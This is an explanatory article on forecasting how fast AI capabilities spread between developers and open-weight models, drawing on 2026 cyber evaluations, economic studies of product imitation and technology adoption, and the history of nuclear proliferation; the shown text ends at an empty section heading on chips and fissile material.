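# Forecasting how fast AI capability spreads from the history of other technologies

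## What is being forecast, and how past technologies are used to forecast it

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the first actor who has it to others. In artificial intelligence (AI), the first actor is usually one of the few companies that can pay to train the largest models, and the ability might be writing software, designing a molecule or breaking into a computer network. People call diffusion proliferation when they discuss it as a risk, because some of those who gain an ability may misuse it. The record of AI covers only a few years, so forecasters often reason from older technologies: nuclear weapons, jet engines, stealth aircraft, strong cryptography, generic drugs and commercial software.

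These forecasts estimate how long a new AI capability will take to spread after one developer first builds a model that has it. The endpoint might be when a second developer has the capability, when anyone can download a model that has it, or when a hundred organisations have it. These times can differ widely, as a case from 2026 shows.

### One capability, several lags

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, as AISI confirmed in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

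A second developer's model completed the same simulation within weeks. By 30 April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

How long it took for a hundred organisations to have the capability depends on whether one counts those with access to Mythos Preview itself or those that could buy a comparable model. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. According to *Project Glasswing*, it gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more. Each of these first had to meet Anthropic's conditions, so the number with access passed a hundred after two months at the earliest. But on 30 April the programmer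 Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* that GPT-5.5 was comparable and already generally available, so a hundred organisations could buy the capability in under a month.

People who wanted a model they could download waited longest. The strongest downloadable model tested in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It got about as far through The Last Ones as a model Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier, then stalled. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a similar delay for the next model in the series, GLM-5.3. AISI declined to predict whether later downloadable models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

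Each of these intervals is a lag, the time between the first actor reaching a capability and a named follower, or class of followers, reaching it. Lags already differed between followers after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. A rival had a better model in 7 months, while an equally good open model took 23 months, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, so a forecast that gives a lag is nearly useless unless it names the follower.

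Even once the follower is named, measuring its lag requires choosing a start date and an end date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given benchmark score to the day a downloadable model with that score came out. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. Raschka's figure for 3 December is 93 days, which is how old the matched score was by then. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer than either figure.

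The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, also assessed GLM-5.2, the model AISI had tested. CAISI (2026) found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it was about six months behind overall and about four months behind in hacking.

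A lag in months is also different from a gap in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of a race between two countries, measures the two separately. If F(t) is the leader's capability at time t and F_B(t) the follower's, the capability gap is G(t) = F(t) − F_B(t), and the calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. Each month, diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap, in addition to any progress from the follower's own research. In a simplified version, the follower advances only through diffusion and the leader's capability grows at a constant rate g. The gap then settles at g/δ, where diffusion closes it as fast as the leader widens it, and the lag settles at 1/δ. If δ is 0.2, the follower stays five months behind whatever the leader's speed, but doubling that speed doubles the gap, so the difference in capability can grow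 while the lag stays the same.

Adoption is the actual use of a technology by those who could obtain it, and it can trail availability by years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts widespread adoption of AI coding assistants among software developers at one to four years after release, and describes substantial obstacles in many other sectors. Writers on economics often call adoption diffusion too, which causes confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, reviews a dispute about adoption under the heading of diffusion. One side expects regulation, liability and the work of reorganising firms to slow AI down. The other side answers that electricity, too, took decades to produce measurable productivity gains, and that people are taking up AI far faster. This dispute has limited bearing on proliferation, where a few early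 and capable misusers may matter more than the average firm.

### What a training run produces

A language model is a long calculation that combines text, converted to numbers, with billions of other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Before training, the weights are random. During a training run, large numbers of specialised chips run the model on enormous quantities of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later stages adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions and works through problems. The developer ends up with a file of weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

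Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading the finished weights onto chips and doing the calculation once for each new piece of output, without changing the weights. This is much cheaper than training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) concluded that far more actors could afford to misuse one of the most advanced models than could afford to build one, which at the time cost tens of millions of dollars. Rethink Priorities estimated that anyone with the weights of BLOOM, a free model similar to GPT-3, could run it for 24 hours on $240 of computing and get 150 million English words. Running a model at the scale of a large business costs far more. The same study estimated that the largest viable deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost 20% as much as developing it, with a range from 10% to 68%.

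Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and others can use the model only through a hosted service. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines full open source as also including the training data and code. The weights matter most for proliferation because they are enough to run the model with suitable software and hardware. AISI notes that once weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

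### Four routes to a capability

Copying means obtaining the same weights, by download, leak or theft. After Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week, according to *AI governance challenges part 3* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank.

Reproduction means training a new model that matches an earlier model's capability without access to that model's weights. The new model's design and training data can differ from the original's.

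Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which transfers some of that other model's capability. In an early example, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training LLaMA further on text from an OpenAI model. According to CFG, this cost under $600. The researchers already had LLaMA's weights, so the low cost reflects copying those weights as well as distillation.

Hosted access means using the model on its developer's computers. It is the quickest route for many organisations, as GPT-5.5 showed, and the only one of the four that the developer can cut off.

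A forecast that follows only one route by which a capability spreads can be badly wrong. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how others reproduce a capability as training methods and chips improve. The largest investors in compute (computing power) discover it first. The compute needed to reach the same performance then falls until smaller companies can afford it, and eventually research collectives and individuals can too. But the basic version of this model assumes that actors have only the capabilities of models they trained themselves. If the first developer or a thief publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them doesn't have to wait for cheaper training, and their lag shrinks to the time the download takes.

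### The inside view and the outside view

The usual justification for looking at past technologies comes from the psychology of prediction. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After a year's work, the members privately estimated that the rest would take between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The expert had known this all along but had still guessed about two years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman regards the close match with the other teams' times as a fluke, and he defends forecasting from similar cases on more general grounds.

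The team had taken what Kahneman calls the inside view: they looked at their own plan, chapters and rate of progress. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside at first and looking at how similar cases turned out. Those cases form the reference class, and forecasting from them is called reference-class forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view of an AI lag would work from a rival's chips, staff and published methods, while one taking the outside view would begin with how long followers have generally taken to catch up.

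The outside view is only a starting point. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) sets out how to combine it with knowledge of the particular case. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive guess about the case at hand, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and then moves the guess towards the class average, moving it further if outcomes are less predictable. In the paper's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If the publisher would pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

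They apply the same reasoning to the margin of error. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, the value typically fell outside the range more than a quarter of the time. Under standard statistical assumptions, knowledge of the particular case multiplies the width of the range for the whole class by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A respectable correlation of 0.4 leaves the range at 92% of its original width. Someone who knows a good deal about one AI company's plans should therefore be nearly as uncertain about its timing as someone who knows only the class, unless such knowledge has predicted timing well in the past.

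Kahneman and Tversky presented these procedures as suggestions that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. Later research found that structured use of analogies can improve forecasts.

### One event, many reference classes

The first step is difficult because any event belongs to many classes with different averages, and nothing in the event settles which class is right. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose a closed model shows a new hacking ability tomorrow, and a forecaster wants to know when a downloadable model will match it. Several major open-weight releases between 2024 and 2026 were two to six months behind on the general index that Raschka used. On hacking, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. In the GPT-3 case, the lag was nearly two years. If the forecaster treats the ability as a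 weapon, the natural class is military technology that states tried to keep secret, which contains no open-weight releases.

Kahneman and Tversky describe a trade-off in choosing a reference class. A broad class gives a better estimate of the spread of outcomes but mixes unlike things, while a narrow one fits better but may contain too few cases to show what can happen. They consider the time a novel product needs to reach the market especially hard to estimate this way, because the instances look too different to compare. Their partial remedy is to compare a different quantity, such as the percentage by which projects overrun their budgets, since development costs themselves may have little in common across industries. The equivalent for diffusion might be the follower's development time as a share of the leader's.

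Six famous technologies are a poor sample because people remember nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft partly for being unusual, and six cases give only a rough idea of how much outcomes vary. LessWrong's *Inside Outside View*, a reference page on a forum where many AI forecasters write, notes that the meaning of "outside view" has widened since Kahneman and Tversky. A single comparison, such as "AI is like nuclear weapons", is an analogy and gives no base rate. It can still be informative if we know why the earlier technology spread quickly or slowly and whether the same cause applies to AI.

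### Five questions for each case

Five questions help find those causes. For AI, the answers often differ between copying weights and reproducing a training run, so a historical case may be a good guide to copying but a bad guide to reproduction.

1. What must the follower copy? It may be an object, a document, a manufacturing process or most of an industry. Copying an AI model takes one file. Reproducing it takes data, code, methods and a great many chips. Sometimes the follower mainly lacks the knowledge that the thing is worth doing, which is how Rethink Priorities explains the delay before Google and its subsidiary DeepMind built models like GPT-3.

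2. Does the copy work by itself? The drawings of an engine do not fly. Weights on suitable hardware do give the follower the original model, with nothing lost in the transfer, and here comparisons with physical machines are at their weakest.

3. Which scarce inputs does it need? These are things that money cannot quickly buy, such as special materials, rare equipment or factory capacity. In the cases that Rethink Priorities studied, access to compute was the main obstacle to building a model, ahead of expertise. Running a finished model also takes chips, though far fewer.

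4. How much tacit knowledge does it need? Tacit knowledge is skill learned by doing that people cannot easily write down. It usually spreads when experienced people change jobs or when followers repeat the leader's mistakes, and both take time. Running BLOOM independently would have taken one very good computer science graduate about three months of effort, by Rethink Priorities' estimate, so a copier needs some skill too.

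5. Does law or secrecy hold it back? Patents, export controls, military classification and a company's decision not to publish can all slow a follower, but they end in different ways. A patent expires on a date that everyone knows in advance. A secret may last for decades or fail in an afternoon. Export controls on advanced chips, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts among the possible barriers to AI development and deployment, bear mostly on reproduction and large-scale use, and do little to stop someone from copying a file that is already public.

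## How quickly new products have been imitated on average

Economists have measured how long followers usually take, and their averages range from about one year to more than forty, mostly because they timed different things. Some measured how soon rivals learned about a new product, some how soon a competing product went on sale, and some how soon whole countries began to use a technology.

### When rivals find out

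The shortest lags are in how long information takes to reach competitors. Mansfield (1985) used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

Another way to time the spread of knowledge is to see when other firms cite it. Citations should come later than leaks, because a firm has to do something with an idea before citing it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* puts the most common citation lag between American firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Caballero and Jaffe, in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, fitted a model to patents and their citations and got a mean lag of only one to two years, so even estimates based on citations depend a good deal on the method.

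### When a competing product goes on sale

Mansfield had already studied imitation itself, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, in work published in 1981. He writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they gathered data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied detailed estimates for the other 14.

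On average, imitating a product cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. The cost covers all of the work of developing and introducing the imitation, including research, a prototype or pilot plant, equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. The time runs from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale.

Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as innovation, even though the imitations were no better than the originals. Imitation was often this expensive because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products, which patents do not disclose and rivals could not easily get.

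The 70% figure compares two development times, so it does not give the lag directly. Suppose an innovator takes five years from first research to launch, and an imitator takes 3.5. If the imitator starts on launch day, the lag is 3.5 years. If it starts 12 to 18 months into the innovator's project, when news of the decision to develop the product typically leaks, both could launch at about the same time. But the imitator would have no finished product to study, so it would probably need longer than 3.5 years.

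Patents often did little to slow imitators. The firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitating their patented products by a median of 11%, with a larger effect in drugs. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that the increase was under 20% for 23 of 33 products, but 100% or more for six. The firms believed that patents had delayed rivals by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

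In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major product innovations in the United States and measured the time from each product's commercial introduction to the point when later competitors began to enter the market. This averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986.

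Agarwal and Gort attribute the shorter interval largely to a decline in the first firm's absolute cost advantage, meaning its ability to produce more cheaply than a newcomer at any scale of production. That advantage shrank because knowledge and skills moved more easily between firms. Growing markets also shortened the interval, presumably because a larger market leaves more room for a second producer to recover its costs. The interval could have grown instead, for example if more complicated products had made entry harder by more than better communications made it easier.

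If this explanation is right, the short modern lags depend on skills being able to move between firms, so they may be a poor guide to technologies whose makers keep experienced people and their knowledge from rivals. They are also a poor guide to how quickly AI weights can be copied, because Mansfield's imitators had to develop their own versions and pay for their own plant, which is much closer to reproducing a training run than to downloading a file.

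### When industries and countries take it up

Competing versions of a new product appear faster than its use spreads. In the American coal, steel, railway and brewing industries, Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to begin using an important new technique. Computers spread faster. According to *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, the average mainframe in use between 1968 and 1983 was at most six to seven years behind the best, and the average improved as fast as the best.

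Comparisons between countries show the longest lags. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after invention on average. Historical records often don't show when a technology first reached a country, so the paper inferred the date from the shape of the later growth in the technology's use there.

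A simplified version of the equation used in this line of research is

y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D),

where y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term adds c/(t − τ − D) to the growth rate, which is c divided by the number of years since the technology arrived. Ten years after arrival it adds c/10 a year, and fifty years after arrival only c/50. A country where growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have started recently. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft estimates b and c from American data, then holds them fixed while estimating a and D for each other country. For steam and motor ships, which it dates to 1788, this gives arrival in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

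In that draft the mean lag was 47 years but the median was 35, because a few very long lags raise the mean. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 18%. This suggests that the type of technology matters more than who the follower is when choosing a reference class, at least if the followers are countries.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, used the same approach to separate when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. In the equation, a later arrival moves the curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average arrival lag was 42 years. A tenth of the lags were 8 years or less, and another tenth were 82 years or more. Non-Western countries used the technologies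 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) replicated the earlier study and found similar averages. It extended the data to 31 technologies, adding renewable energy, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The mean lag was 41 years, and developing economies used the technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The table shows some of the mean lags from the two studies.

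| Technology | Year of invention | Mean lag in years, Comin and Mestieri | Mean lag in years, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | not included | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | not included | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | not included | 2 |

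These lags are much longer than Agarwal and Gort's 3.4 years partly because they are measured from invention, which can come decades before anyone has a product worth buying. The lag for electric cars, for instance, is measured from a General Motors prototype. The averages also include many poor countries, which may lack the money, roads or electricity that a technology needs. And a country can adopt a technology it can't make, for example by buying steamships abroad for its merchant fleet. National adoption lags are therefore a reasonable guide to when AI will be in use across the world, but they are little help in predicting when a second developer will be able to build a given model.

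### Products that nobody copied

Most of these averages leave out some of the slowest cases. A product that never attracts a competitor has no entry date, so it can't be included in an average time to entry. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with data from both rich and poor countries, which favours technologies that spread widely. They assume that these 25 technologies are representative of all those from the period, but a technology that never spread beyond three countries would not have qualified.

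A study's end date can also distort a trend. If the data stop in 1986, a product introduced in 1980 can show a lag of at most six years, while one introduced in 1900 can show a lag of several decades. Unless researchers account for recent products that still have no competitor, the lags for recent products will look too short.

One remedy is to measure the share of all products, including those not yet copied, that competitors had copied by a given date. Mansfield reports that competitors imitated 60% of the patented, successful innovations in the sample within four years. If the chance of imitation were the same every year, it would be about 20% a year, and half the products would be copied after about three years. This figure still excludes commercial failures, which few firms would want to copy.

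The country studies may be biased in the other direction, making their published average lags somewhat too high. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because the equation placed adoption more than ten years before the technology existed. This removes estimates that are far too short, but estimates that are too long can remain if they look plausible and precise.

### Whether the lags have kept falling

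Both kinds of study find that lags have shortened. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft found that the average adoption lag across countries was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before digital technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, also found that differences in use between countries narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

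Extending these trends to 2026 is risky. Comin and Hobijn warn that their trend cannot continue forever, since a lag that shrinks by 4.3 years every decade eventually falls below zero. With Agarwal and Gort's figures, the forecast depends heavily on the type of curve. If one dates their first average to 1900 and their last to 1976, the middle of its period, a straight line through the two reaches zero around 1985. A curve that falls by a constant percentage halves about every 23 years and gives a lag of about nine months in 2026. That is close to the seven months a rival took to produce a better model than GPT-3. But a curve drawn through two averages is weak evidence, and the match could easily be a coincidence.

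Using the newest data, Fink and colleagues estimate that adoption lags shortened by 0.9% for each later year of invention before 1990 and by 5.7% afterwards. But the only technologies from after 1990 in their sample are 2G, 3G and 4G. These are successive versions of one technology, and operators could reuse much of what they had already built. Only 98 of the 251 country estimates for them were usable. The data also include everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, so they measure availability more than adoption. Solar power and electric cars, with lags of 56 and 37 years, do not fit a steady decline.

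There is also some evidence that knowledge now moves less easily between American firms, which would undercut the main cause that Agarwal and Gort identified. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, argues in *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) that diffusion from market leaders to followers has declined, widening the technological gap between them. It draws on data about the concentration of patents and patent lawsuits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, disputes this in *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024), objecting that the underlying model assumes that market power and weaker innovation are the root causes.

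Agarwal and Gort's 3.4 years is therefore a safer starting point for a new physical product than the nine months obtained by extending their trend. A forecaster who expects a shorter lag in AI needs evidence from AI itself, or a reason why the usual obstacles to imitation are weaker for AI.

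## Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than almost any other invention of their time. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk that jet engines, radar and electronic computers date from the same period and are now everywhere, but only nine countries have the bomb. Yet the Soviet Union, the first country to follow the United States, tested a bomb only four years after it. The nuclear case can therefore support a forecast of four years or of several decades, depending on which follower is used.

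### When each country got the bomb

The dates in the table come from *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints a 1995 article by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. The last column gives the time since the first American test.

| Country | Programme began | First test or weapon | Length of programme in years | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | – |
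| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 7 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 15 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 19 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | 11 | 23 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | 29 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | 34 |

Israel has never admitted to having a bomb, so its dates are estimates. The table omits Pakistan and North Korea, which first tested bombs in 1998 and 2006, 53 and 61 years after the first US test. Pakistan had already admitted by the mid-1990s that it had the components of a bomb. South Africa has dismantled its six warheads, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states.

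Programmes became longer, from four or five years to about ten, but the lags behind the United States grew much more. South Africa got the bomb 34 years after the United States and spent only eight of those years on its programme. For every country in the table from France onwards, more than half of the lag had passed before the programme began. Some of these countries could not have started much sooner because they lacked money, engineers or a nuclear industry. Still, a forecaster who considered only how long a bomb takes to build would have missed most of the delay.

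The table covers only countries that succeeded. By a rough count, 34 countries tried to get the bomb and 9 succeeded. The successful countries took 14 years on average, with a standard deviation of 13. The unsuccessful ones spent 20 years on average, with a standard deviation of 11, excluding six countries whose history is unclear, such as Iran, Canada and Spain. Because a programme can't last less than zero years, such a wide spread around 14 suggests that a few very long programmes raise the average and that a typical success was faster. The eight programmes in the table averaged seven years.

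The figure of 9 out of 34 also can't be read as the odds for a country that is determined to succeed, because it counts Israel, which pursued the bomb ruthlessly, the same as Switzerland, whose effort consisted largely of committees and reports. Many countries decided that a bomb was not in their interest after all. Japan, Germany and South Korea could probably build one if they chose to, and some NATO members might get to use American bombs in a war without having built their own.

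### What was scarce

Physicists could not keep the underlying science secret. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and published the result almost at once. Early in 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised, within about a week of one another, that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it. He now urged Fermi and Joliot-Curie to do the same, but by April Joliot-Curie's team had published measurements showing that one was possible. Ord (2022) judges in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that nobody could have contained the news after that.

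Fissile material, the processed uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, was much harder to get. The bottleneck was the plants that make it from ore. Ord estimates that enriching uranium took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, which at its peak employed one in every thousand Americans. By the end of the war the United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but this would not have stopped others for long, because low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control.

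These plants are also hard to hide. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) argues that other countries can easily notice reactors, fuel and scientists moving across borders. American intelligence followed even South Africa's small covert programme in reasonable detail. But inspectors learned only in the 1990s that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium (Robichaud, *Asterisk*).

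Design knowledge was a much lower barrier. In 1964 Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked physicists with recent doctorates to design a bomb from published sources alone. Three people worked on the Nth Country Experiment, and by 1967 they had a credible design, according to declassified records released by the National Security Archive (2025). They were unusually able physicists, and unlike the wartime scientists they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. In their report, they estimated that a small country's main expense would be the fissile material, at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them.

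### Skills that documents don't carry

Nobody built the Livermore design, and building a bomb takes skills that a design on paper doesn't supply. The Manhattan Project's own scientists underestimated the need for these skills. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory set up to design the first bombs, because the work would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had not expected to be difficult.

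The Soviet programme is MacKenzie's main example. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb in 1945, and the Soviet team set out to copy it. This took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Officials questioned why Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, needed as many as 70 people, but the work eventually took many times that number. Khariton later said that the Soviet scientists had still needed to do all the same calculations and experiments.

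Britain had a better start, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and could write down what they remembered. In 1944 British officials planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon alone. Building the bomb took five years, and it differed from the one the team had meant to copy.

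These durations don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and the British struggled to get skilled staff released from other government work. The first test of every foreign programme seems to have succeeded, which MacKenzie accepts as evidence against the thesis. Livermore's beginning is a cleaner comparison, though not a pure test of copying, because its designers deliberately tried something new. Its staff had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests, in 1953, still failed.

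*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (weapons of mass destruction), by Michael Dennis in the CIA's journal on intelligence, reaches a more moderate conclusion. It argues that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. Press reports suggest that China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two, and Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's own work. On this evidence, tacit knowledge explains a delay of some years, but not why most countries still have no bomb eighty years after the first one was built.

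Followers did gain something from seeing the leader succeed. MacKenzie describes a feeling in postwar France that only a superpower could build a bomb. Britain's 1952 test undermined that belief, and two years later the French government committed to building a bomb of its own.

### The forecasts of the 1960s

The first nuclear forecasts underestimated how fast the weapons would spread. In 1949 an American intelligence report put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The Soviet Union tested one within months. Later forecasts overestimated the spread. Robichaud cites a survey in Asterisk that found most classified and academic studies from 1949 to 1964 treated further spread as inevitable.

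In the best-known example, US President John F. Kennedy warned that without a ban on nuclear tests there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 21 March 1963). He then spoke of a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25. There were actually six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting Israel and India.

Kennedy was relying on a secret study that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had delivered a month earlier. According to Peter Lavoy, a former security official whom Asterisk quotes, McNamara thought that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many others could follow soon after, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

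Only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India and South Africa got it within the next six years, and the other four never did. The study was fairly good at identifying candidates, since it named four of the six countries that have built the bomb since 1963 and missed only Pakistan and North Korea. It was much worse at predicting when countries would get the bomb and how many would. State Department analysts had a similar record. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute, they wrongly expected West Germany and perhaps Sweden to build nuclear weapons but were more accurate about China and Pakistan.

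These forecasters could judge which countries had the industry and scientists to build a bomb, but they often assumed that those countries would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make the bomb had yet resisted doing so. He was generalizing from three or four countries, all of which had badly wanted the bomb. The CIA made a similar mistake after India's test. It had expected only one country to cross the nuclear threshold between 1966 and 1976, but in 1975 it listed ten that might. Only three countries have acquired the bomb since the test.

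*A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (Rostow, 1964), a memorandum by a senior American official, instead treated each country's decision as a political and military calculation and argued that the United States should work on the specific factors behind it. A government Committee on Nuclear Proliferation also argued in the mid-1960s that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread. Kennedy's forecast is hard to score because it was a warning about what would happen if governments failed to act, and they did act, beginning with a partial test ban later in 1963.

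### Why so few countries built it

Robichaud's explanation, in Asterisk, is that the great majority of countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. The other common explanations are a treaty, alliances and cost. All three affect that decision, so nobody can separate their effects completely, but the dates and the countries on McNamara's list give some idea of how much each mattered.

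The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, too late to explain why the world had six nuclear powers in 1970 instead of the ten forecast in 1963. It was also weak at first, since France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. Countries that did not want the bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign, so the treaty's long membership list is poor evidence that it restrained them. After India's test in 1974, supplier countries agreed on controls for nuclear exports, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, gained staff and skill. These measures raised the cost and risk of a weapons programme, and they probably explain more of the slow spread since then than of the error in the 1963 forecast.

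Alliances fit McNamara's list better. West Germany, Japan and Australia all had American protection, and none of them built a bomb. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its allies. But Sweden, which belonged to neither alliance, also gave up the idea, while Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies. A security guarantee evidently made the bomb less attractive, but it didn't determine whether a country built one.

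Cost alone explains less. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa all built a bomb, while Sweden and Japan, which were much richer, did not. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a prime minister of Pakistan, spoke of eating grass or leaves to pay for one. Cost probably mattered most for governments that were only mildly interested and might have acquired a bomb as insurance if it had been cheap.

That leaves lack of demand, which I take to be the largest factor.

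Thirty-four of the world's roughly 190 countries have tried to get the bomb, and about two dozen now keep some ability to build one as a hedge without doing so. A bomb can deter an enemy, but it has few other uses, earns no money, and would bring most governments sanctions and suspicion. Companies and governments, by contrast, want capable AI models for ordinary work. A forecaster who expects AI to spread as slowly as nuclear weapons did therefore assumes a reluctance that few AI developers have shown. The Soviet Union, which wanted the bomb badly and had the means to build it, is a closer match for a well-funded AI rival than Sweden.

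### Whether chips resemble fissile material

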